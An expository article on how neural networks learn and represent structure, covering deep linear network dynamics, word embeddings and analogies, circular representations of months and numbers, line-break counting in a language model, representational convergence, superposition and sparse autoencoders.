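The family-tree network of 1986 learned to encode each person's generation because people of the same generation have similar kinds of relatives. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains how gradient descent finds such regularities, using a network simple enough that an exact formula describes the whole course of its training.

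### A table of living things

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties. Each item has its own input neuron, so the input alone does not show that a canary is more like a salmon than like an oak. The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearities. Here is a slightly enlarged version of the researchers' example:

| Item | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
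|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A singular value decomposition writes such a table as a sum of simpler tables, called modes. Each mode combines a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its singular value s measures its strength. To find the patterns across the items, one counts the properties that each pair shares. An item shares 3 with itself, 2 with the other item of its kind, and 1 with each item of the other kind. The eigenvectors of this table of counts are the patterns, and the eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values:

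| Pattern (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | s² | s | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 7 | 2.65 | Nothing, since it is the same for all items |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 3 | 1.73 | Animals from plants |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | Canary from salmon |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | Oak from rose |

For example, multiplying the counts by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for each animal and −3 for each plant. The squares add up to 12, the number of ones in the original table, and the first two modes account for 10 of the 12. If a network has learned only some of the modes, it makes these predictions for the salmon:

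| Modes learned | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | ½ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| First two | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first mode gives every item the average of all four, and the second corrects this to the average animal or the average plant. With two modes, the network makes the same predictions for the canary and the salmon.

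In this case, reducing dimensions and learning relationships are the same thing. Two coordinates can hold the first two modes, and leaving out the other two modes places the canary and the salmon at the same point. A hidden layer with only two neurons could do no better than keep the first two modes, for the same reason that Baldi and Hornik's linear autoencoder keeps the strongest principal components.

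### Strong relationships first

With at least four hidden neurons, the network eventually learns every mode and reproduces the whole table, but it learns the modes at different times. Saxe and colleagues assume that training starts from small random weights and that the inputs are uncorrelated. Each mode then develops independently of the others. If a is the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far, and a0 is its value at the start, then

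a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a0)

where τ depends on the learning rate and sets the unit of time. This is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. The mode is almost complete after

t = (τ/s) ln(s/a0)

With a0 = 0.001 and the singular values above, the first mode takes 3.0τ to learn, the second 4.3τ and the last two 6.9τ. The logarithm changes little between modes, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

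The network learns strong modes faster because it has two layers. The strength of a mode is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second, w1w2. Gradient descent changes each weight at a rate equal to the remaining error, s − w1w2, times the other weight. While both weights are tiny, they grow exponentially at a rate of about s. A network without a hidden layer has only one weight per mode, and the remaining error shrinks at the same relative rate for every mode. Such a network takes between 6.9τ and 7.9τ to get within 0.001 of the correct value for each mode in the table, and the weakest modes finish slightly earlier.

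*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes deep linear networks as a tractable model of how depth affects learning, since the hidden layer changes only how learning proceeds.

The hidden representation changes in the same order. An item's coordinate for each mode is √a times its value in that mode's pattern (scaled to length 1). The four items start at almost the same point, then separate into animals and plants, and finally into individual items. As in the linear autoencoder, the network may spread these coordinates over several neurons. Saxe and colleagues compared this with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network that had learned about more species. That network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and then individual species. Saxe and colleagues also generated data by letting properties mutate occasionally along the branches of a family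 tree, and calculated that broader distinctions had larger singular values.

Learning in this order produces temporary errors. For the property "flies", the first two modes each contribute ¼ to the prediction for the salmon, and the third contributes −½. Because the network learns the third mode last, it begins to predict that salmon fly. With the starting value above, the prediction rises to about 0.38 before it falls back to zero, although no training example showed a flying salmon. The error occurs because the network applies what it has learned about animals in general before it has learned to tell them apart. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones.

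Real data also contain accidental patterns. Suppose that a category has K_o items and K_f properties, in a table with N_o items and N_f properties. Each of its properties is present with probability p inside the category and q everywhere else. The researchers calculate a quantity they call coherence:

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

The network learns nothing about a category if its coherence, C, is 1 or less. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the first factor of C is 1. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can find it. A category with 30 of each has a coherence of 0.71, so the network can't distinguish it from noise.

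### From tables to text

Text does not come with a list of properties, but one can build a similar table by counting which words occur near each other. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector. It trains these vectors to distinguish pairs of words that occur close together in real text from random pairs. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P_i and P_j their individual probabilities. If words followed one another at random, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from this:

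PMI = ln(P_ij / (P_iP_j))

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that the ideal dot product of two word2vec vectors is essentially the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of their words, which measures how much more often the words occur together than they would by chance. In practice, the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce the whole PMI table, so some relationships are lost, and the 2014 result does not determine which ones.

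Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this question for a close approximation to word2vec. They simplified its error formula for small vectors and reduced the influence of frequent words. Training then minimizes the squared difference between the dot products and a new table:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

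| How often the words occur together, compared with chance | PMI | M |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −∞ | −2 |
| Equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Ten times as often | 2.30 | 1.64 |

M and PMI are nearly equal when words occur together about as often as chance predicts, but M cannot fall below −2. This lower bound matters because a least-squares fit to PMI uses too much of its capacity on pairs that rarely or never occur together.

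If the vectors have d dimensions, the best solution uses the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. When training starts from small values, it adds these eigenvectors one at a time, strongest first, and the learning time has the same form as in the table of living things. Karkada and colleagues trained their model on two billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that each of the strongest directions corresponded to a recognisable topic. The model learned directions close to those of word2vec, in a similar order, and scored similarly on standard tests. The proof covers only the simplified model, so the evidence for this agreement is experimental.

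Language models learn by predicting the next token rather than from pairs of nearby words. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the analysis to a simplified version of that task and again finds that concepts correspond to principal components of the data. But with one weighted version of the squared error, the network learned all the components at the same time, so whether a network learns the strongest relationships first depends on the error measure as well as on depth.

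### King minus man plus woman

Word vectors became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic, although they are not trained to do so. To complete "man is to woman as king is to what?", one calculates king − man + woman and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The expected answer is "queen". *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning* (2020) gives this formula and uses such analogies as a standard check on its own vectors.

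Korchinski, Bahri and Karkada (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain it with a model in which words have yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or male, that determine which words they occur with. Suppose that "prince" occurs near royal words 8 times as often as near other words, and near male words 4 times as often as near female ones. If these factors multiply, the relative frequencies are:

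| Word | Frequency near "prince" | Logarithm to base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 0 |
| Man | 4 | 2 |
| Queen | 8 | 3 |
| King | 32 | 5 |

In logarithms, king − man + woman is 5 − 2 + 0 = 3, which is the value for queen. With raw frequencies, the result would be 29, but the value for queen is 8. If the logarithms match in this way for every neighbouring word, the four words form a parallelogram, in which the step from man to woman is the same as the step from king to queen. The model thus accounts for an earlier observation that analogies work better with logarithms.

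It also explains why analogies still work when researchers remove from the text every case where the paired words in a relation, such as king and queen or man and woman, occur together. Each word still occurs with "prince" and thousands of others, which is enough to position its vector. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) instead proves exact conditions for vector arithmetic to work. One is that a certain measure of how often the two words of a pair occur together must be the same for every pair. But the proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the entire table exactly, which short vectors cannot do.

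A correct answer in the analogy test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the usual procedure excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. For example, if king = (4, 1), queen = (4, −1), man = (1, 0.1) and woman = (1, −0.1), then king − man + woman = (4, 0.8). This is only a tenth of the way from king to queen, so the closest word is still king. But since the test excludes king, man and woman, it returns queen if no other word is closer, and counts the analogy as solved. High scores can therefore occur because words like king and queen are near each other, even when the offsets hardly match.

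The exclusion can also make a relationship appear that is not in the vectors. If the question is "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the test cannot return "doctor", even if that is by far the closest word. A better test would measure how parallel and how long the offsets are, and compare the result with that of choosing the nearest neighbour of the third word.

### Why months form a circle

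An offset works for a relationship between two values, such as male and female, but months need a different shape because December is next to January. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such circles to the text. They found that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the time between them. March and May, for example, occur together about as often as October and December because both pairs are two months apart.

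The four seasons are enough to show why this produces a circle. Suppose the table M contains 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons, and 0 for opposite ones. Its eigenvectors are:

| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The first eigenvector is the same for all seasons, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The next two have equal eigenvalues and give winter the coordinates (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1), which places the seasons on a circle in the order of the year. The last alternates between 1 and −1 and bends the circle up and down in a third dimension.

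With more points, the coordinates become sines and cosines that complete one, two, three or more cycles per year. The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes for the months, so the shape is mainly a circle, with ripples added by the faster waves. Historical years form a sequence with two ends, so the same theory predicts an open curve with ripples. The predicted shapes closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

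The circle also remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that named two months, provided that the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. The frequencies of many other words, presumably including "snow" and "beach", also vary with the time of year, and the months' relationships with these words preserve the months' order. The researchers prove that this happens when a hidden variable, here the time of year, affects the frequencies of many words. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In music, for example, it predicts that vectors for chords form the circle of fifths.

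These results explain why the circles exist, but a model may represent months on a circle without using the circle to calculate with them.

### Adding on circles

A circle would be a convenient tool for modular addition, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit, as on a clock. Let a number n correspond to the angle θn = 360° × n/12. The position of a sum follows from two trigonometric identities:

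cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

sin(θa + θb) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb

To find the month six months after August, the network adds the angles 240° for August and 180° for six months. The cosine of the sum is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 60°, which is February, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 360° from the sum of 420°.

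In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers trained on modular addition use periodic features of this kind. This suggested that a language model might answer questions about months by moving around the circle of months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. When the time to add was no longer than one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 percent of their questions about months, 92 percent about weekdays and 97 percent about hours.

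They first looked for the layer that combines the two inputs. They searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream along which copying activations from one question to another would change the answer as predicted. For example, copying the part for "two months" into a question about October should produce December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could exchange the starting month or the number of months with over 95 percent success. Immediately after it, success for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and the directions for the answer had appeared. So this MLP does most of the addition. But the circle of months was not reliably detectable at that position in the text until layers 22 to 25.

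To answer a question such as "six months after August", the model first adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers at layer 18 and only later converts the sum to a month. When Feucht and colleagues copied the layer's result from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to output 14 and never a month. (It sometimes output 114 instead, perhaps because questions about months never require the hundreds digit.) Even for questions that the model answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the copied result was the right sum 63 percent of the time.

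The model does use circles to add, but these circles represent numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), a post by the company where many of these researchers work, explains that the model represents a number by its remainders, each of which is a position on a circle. The number 17 is at position 1 on a circle of length 2, position 2 on a circle of length 5, position 7 on one of length 10, and position 17 on one of length 100. To add 6 and 8, the model finds the sum on each circle separately, getting 0, 4, 4 and 14, which together represent 14.

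The largest circle by itself could represent all these numbers, but neighbours such as 16 and 17 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, while on the circle of length 2 they are at opposite points. Switching off two neurons that encode whether the sum is odd or even shifted the model's answers towards neighbouring numbers.

Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP in layer 18, that write to these circles. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. When the researchers kept these neurons and switched off the rest of that MLP, accuracy was 86 percent. They also trained probes for the number circles on addition problems alone. When they used these probes to set new positions on the circles during questions about months, weekdays and hours, the answers changed accordingly.

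This is strong evidence that the number circles affect the answers, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to control the answers this way. At normal size, other activations may also contribute. A personal website, *Algorithms in a real LLM*, reports an independent reproduction of the probes. The experiments do not show whether the circle of months helps to turn August into 8. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 into February or test the mechanism in other models. A summary from IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI, describes related work by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who found that three language models arrange numbers along spirals and add them by a similar method.

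### Counting characters along a curve

A language model predicting text with a fixed line width has to predict a line break when the next word would not fit, even though it receives tokens instead of individual characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their company, Anthropic, does this. In their main example, the line is 50 characters wide and already contains 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

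The researchers averaged the activations after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages lay along a twisting curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it took six principal components to capture 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe could still predict the count well, with an R² of 0.985, even though the curve was not a straight line.

A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts far enough apart, and 150 separate directions would use up much of the residual stream. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise. Gurnee and colleagues show that it also explains the ripples. If one starts with vectors that are similar only to their close neighbours and compresses them into a few dimensions, distant points become slightly similar again in alternating bands. This is the same mathematics of sines and cosines that Karkada and colleagues use for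 months and years. (How well a sparse autoencoder can represent such a curve is a matter for the next section.)

The model also represents the line width along a curve, and some attention heads compare the character count with the width by rotating one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version, each character corresponds to 2 degrees on a circle, so a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If an attention head adds 10 degrees to the angle of the current count, the two vectors point the same way when the count is 45, so their dot product is largest when five characters remain. With a single straight coordinate, the head could only multiply the count by the width, and the product would keep rising with the count instead of peaking when five characters remain.

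A single head does not measure every distance precisely. One head in the study, for example, responded similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different rotations cover different ranges, and together they place the number of remaining characters on a curve in two dimensions. The model represents the length of the next word in directions nearly perpendicular to those two, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not.

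Researchers used two interventions to test whether the model uses the curve for the character count. First, they removed the six directions that contain the curve. This greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. Second, in the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activation for the current count with the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six directions. Both tests gave similar results for the remaining characters.

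A third experiment started from the attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break. Some of these heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character sequences tested had only a moderate effect. Those with a large effect were mostly related to code, and sequences that the counting heads attended to more strongly tended to disrupt the prediction more.

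These tests are better evidence than the shape alone, but the full mechanism is unknown. For example, the researchers did not determine how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the task with openly available models and finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

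Goodfire reports that, across a broader set of tasks, moving activations along curves like these changes a model's behaviour in an orderly way. This suggests that the curves can be used to control the model, but testing whether the model normally uses a curve also requires removing it or exchanging its contents without rescaling them, as in the counting experiments.

### Do different models learn the same relationships?

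If relationships in the data determine the shapes inside a network, different networks might learn the same shapes. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a true reality behind appearances.

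Different models are supposed to converge on the same pattern of similarities among the data, although their individual neurons and coordinates differ. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes this pattern as a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), like the one behind word2vec, but for events in the world instead of words. Dogs and leads often appear together in photographs and in sentences, so an image model and a language model could learn the same relationship between them.

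The main evidence that models converge comes from comparing neighbours. Researchers give pictures to an image model and their captions to a language model, then count how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the first model match its caption's ten nearest in the second. With 1,001 unrelated pairs, about 1 percent would match by chance. Studies have found that this agreement increases with the models' ability. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

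Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to how similar their representations are. One such reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while models with 32 and 40 layers give 1,280. If the scores were independent random numbers from the same normal distribution, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average for 144 comparisons and 3.3 for 1,280. Scores from real layers are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still favour deeper models.

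To correct for this, researchers can shuffle how inputs are paired between the two models and measure how much similarity remains by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews these results, centred kernel alignment and two other measures of overall similarity largely stopped increasing with model size after this correction. The number of shared neighbours still increased, but the models agreed only on which inputs are neighbours, not on the distances between them.

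Two models can give every input the same nearest neighbour but place the inputs at different distances from each other. Suppose one model places three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 10. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the third is much farther from the others in the second model. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

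The correction is now disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the increase in overall similarity can disappear because the correction is applied to the highest score across layers, so its disappearance doesn't prove that the overall patterns fail to converge. So far, there is good evidence that more capable models increasingly give items the same neighbours, but it is still uncertain whether their larger arrangements of items also become more alike.

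*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that even models in complete agreement could share only a statistical model of whatever produced their data, rather than the one true description of reality. Two word2vec models trained on the same text should have similar patterns of dot products simply because they approximate the same table. Agreement between images and captions is harder to explain this way, but people write captions to describe what they see in the images, so the two kinds of data share human choices about what to mention as well as facts about the world.

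## How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

A layer with only two dimensions can encode five features if few of them are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, and because two dimensions cannot fit five directions at right angles, the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it complicates the idea that networks learn by reducing dimensions. A layer with far fewer dimensions than the data may still represent a great many properties, with occasional mistakes, rather than reducing the data to a few.

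Researchers came to the idea through polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous one, in the image network InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons have to help encode several features, so we would expect mixtures like this. Researchers now dispute whether that explains the cat-and-car neuron.

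### Five features in a plane

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in very small networks trained on made-up data, where they knew what the features were. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into m dimensions and recover them:

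h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The network estimates that feature by taking the dot product of h with the same direction, adding a bias and applying the ReLU. Training reduces the squared error of these estimates, with some features weighted more heavily than others.

Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, much as PCA would, whatever the sparsity. Adding the ReLU makes the number of features it keeps depend on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of different importance and two dimensions. When all the features were always active, it encoded the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it encoded four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it encoded all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

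The pentagon is easy to check by hand. Take five vectors of length 1, at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The dot product of two neighbours is 0.309, and that of two non-neighbours is −0.809. Let every bias be −0.31. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, its own reading is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its neighbours come to 0.309 − 0.31, just below zero, and the ReLU turns this into zero. The other two are far below zero. Here are the readings for some combinations:

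| Active, with strength 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers the right feature, but its value is too low. Trained networks correct for this by using longer vectors. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the feature's output would be 0.99 and its neighbours' outputs would still be zero.

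In the last row, the vectors for features 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.618 that points in the same direction as feature 2's vector, so the network detects neither of the features that are present and instead outputs feature 2, which is absent. No other way of reading the layer could fix this, because feature 2 alone, with strength 0.618, produces the same h.

### Why sparsity matters

If each of the five features is active with probability p, independently of the others, then the share of inputs with two or more active features, among those with at least one, is 84 percent for p = 0.5, 20 percent for p = 0.1 and 2 percent for p = 0.01. Encoding an extra feature helps whenever that feature is active, which has probability p. It does harm mainly when another feature is active at the same time, which has probability p² for any given pair. The benefit of encoding extra features therefore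 grows relative to the harm as features become rarer.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can ignore the second feature, or it can store both in opposite directions:

h = x1 − x2

x1′ = ReLU(h)

x2′ = ReLU(−h)

Each feature by itself comes out perfectly, but if both are active they cancel. Let the features be either 0 or 1, leave out the bias, and let an error in the second feature count I times as much as an error in the first, with I no larger than 1. Ignoring the second feature then costs Ip on average, while sharing the dimension costs (1 + I)p². Sharing is better if

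p < I / (1 + I)

The threshold is ½ for equally important features and 1/11 if the second feature is only a tenth as important. At the threshold, the best solution jumps from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues found such jumps in trained networks too, and called them phase changes. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly and found that some of the transitions are gradual.

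One can also ask what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself. Elhage and colleagues divide the squared length of its vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the vectors onto its direction:

D_i = |W_i|² / sum over j of (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension, and the five together use up exactly two. Features in opposite pairs have ½ each. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values gathered at a few such fractions, which belong to triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this tidy geometry is partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

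Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which offer much more room than two. The dot product of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If ten other features are active with strength 1, they disturb the reading of a given feature by about √10 × 0.016 = 0.05. With 1,000 active features, the disturbance is about 0.5, which is enough to obscure many readings. The noise therefore grows with the number of active features and hardly depends on the total number the layer represents.

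Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements, gives a similar result. Recovering a list of n numbers, at most k of them nonzero, takes on the order of k ln(n/k) measurements, which correspond to a layer's dimensions. For k = 10, going from 10,000 possible features to a million raises this quantity only from 69 to 115. But Elhage and colleagues add that k is not fixed in their setting. If a network learns twice as many features, each as frequent as before, twice as many are active at a time, and the number of dimensions has to double. A layer can therefore hold huge numbers of features in superposition only if most of them are very rare.

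Many features in language are probably rare. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens.

When two features always occurred together and there were too few dimensions to represent everything, the toy networks encoded their sum and dropped their difference, as PCA does with the two greenhouse thermometers. When the features were sparser, the networks again gave them separate directions. Elhage and colleagues conclude that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with PCA suited to correlated features and superposition to sparse ones. A trained network can presumably use both, so its layers may combine some correlated features while still holding more features than they have dimensions.

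The toy networks could also compute with features in superposition. Computing the absolute value of a number exactly takes two ReLU neurons, one for each sign, so 40 neurons can handle 20 numbers. Given 100 sparse numbers, a network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 20 of them. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations look coherent and its weaker ones look mixed, a pattern researchers had already seen in language models. Elhage and colleagues call the resemblance suggestive, but say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

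### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds features in superposition, neither its neurons nor its principal components will reveal them one by one. A sparse autoencoder tries to find their directions from recorded activations. Like an ordinary autoencoder, it learns to reproduce its input. But its code is usually much longer than the input, and what prevents it from simply copying is a penalty on the size of the code's entries:

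f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

error = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f1 + f2 + ... + fn)

Here h is the layer's activation vector and f is the code. The columns of W_d are the dictionary items, and the reconstruction ĥ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the few items whose entries in f are nonzero. Each item has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries of f and lengthening the items. A larger λ gives sparser codes but worse reconstructions.

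Suppose one feature at a time is active in the pentagon, with strength 1. A dictionary made of the two axes and their opposites reconstructs all five vectors perfectly, but the entries of the code add up to 1.26 on average, compared with 1 for a dictionary of the five true directions. The penalty is therefore lower for the true features. In another comment published with the toy models, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge report that a sparse autoencoder tested on artificial data with known features found items almost identical to those features. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

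The penalty also makes the entries too small. If one item with strength x is active, the squared error plus the penalty is (x − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = x − λ/2. Many newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the largest entries. One such dictionary, released in May 2026 on Neuronpedia (a website for exploring features), has about 65,000 items for one layer of Qwen3-32B. That model's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so the dictionary has about 13 items per dimension.

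Two results from Anthropic made the method popular. In October 2023, its researchers applied sparse autoencoders to a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. The dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 items. Many items responded to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and people found them easier to interpret than the neurons. In May 2024, the company scaled the method up to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million items. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes items for immunology, coding errors and the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge item, the model brought up the bridge whatever the question.

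### Millions of features and ten dimensions

Cheng and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of language models' representations at around ten. That seems to contradict a dictionary of thousands or millions of features, but the two numbers count different things. The pentagon, with one active feature of varying strength, makes this plain:

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Features | 5 |
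| Width | 2 |
| Linear dimension (participation ratio) | 2 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 |

All the points lie on five rays that start at the origin. Only the strength of the active feature can change along a ray, so the intrinsic dimension is 1 even though the dataset contains five features. If k features are active and their strengths vary independently, the points near a given input fill k dimensions. Features that are inactive there don't add to the local dimension, but they are still in the dictionary.

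Both numbers could therefore be right in a real model if about ten features were active in each text. But Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used up to about 300 items per token. If the models Cheng and colleagues measured have close to that many active features, the features can't vary independently. Most of them would have to vary in groups or be too weak to affect the distances between texts. Groups are likely, because items for related things often occur together. A Portuguese contract, for example, may activate separate items for the language, legal style and the names of the parties.

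Because of the way researchers estimate intrinsic dimension, a value of ten also does not directly give the number of active features. There are about 10^33 ways to choose ten features from 10,000, so among 10,000 texts hardly any two would have the same active features, unless features come in groups. A text's nearest neighbours would then differ from it both in which features are active and in how strong they are, and the estimate mixes these two kinds of difference.

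The dictionary's count can also mislead, because one curved coordinate can take up many items. Suppose the twelve months are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. Four items, the two axes and their opposites, can reconstruct every month, and the entries of the code add up to 1.24 on average. With a separate item for each month, the sum is 1, so a penalty on the sum favours the longer dictionary, even though each month's position depends only on the time of year. Gurnee and colleagues found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a family of dictionary items, each for its own range, covered the curve that represents the number of characters in a line.

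### What a dictionary can get wrong

Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders declined somewhat after 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that made feature dictionaries for the same model reported different results, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vaguer on closer inspection. A feature labelled "God", for example, might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. The dictionaries also generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

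A more basic doubt is whether the items reflect anything the model has learned. Thomas Heap and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automated procedure then rated how well short descriptions matched the items, and the scores were similar to those for trained models. A likely reason is that text has plenty of structure before a model processes it. Even a random transformer gives the word "Monday" its own vector, so a dictionary can have an item for "Monday" that is very easy to describe. A good score is therefore weak evidence of learned features unless it clearly exceeds the score for a random network.

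The objective can also favour the wrong items. In the earlier rectangle of four berries, colour (1 or −1) is on one axis and shape (1 or −1) is on the other. One dictionary has four items, for red, blue, round and long. Each berry needs two of them, with strength 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ. Another dictionary has one item for each of the four kinds of berry. Each berry needs a single item with strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the berries perfectly, so the sparse autoencoder's objective would favour the second, which lists four kinds of berry even though the layer encodes colour and shape separately.

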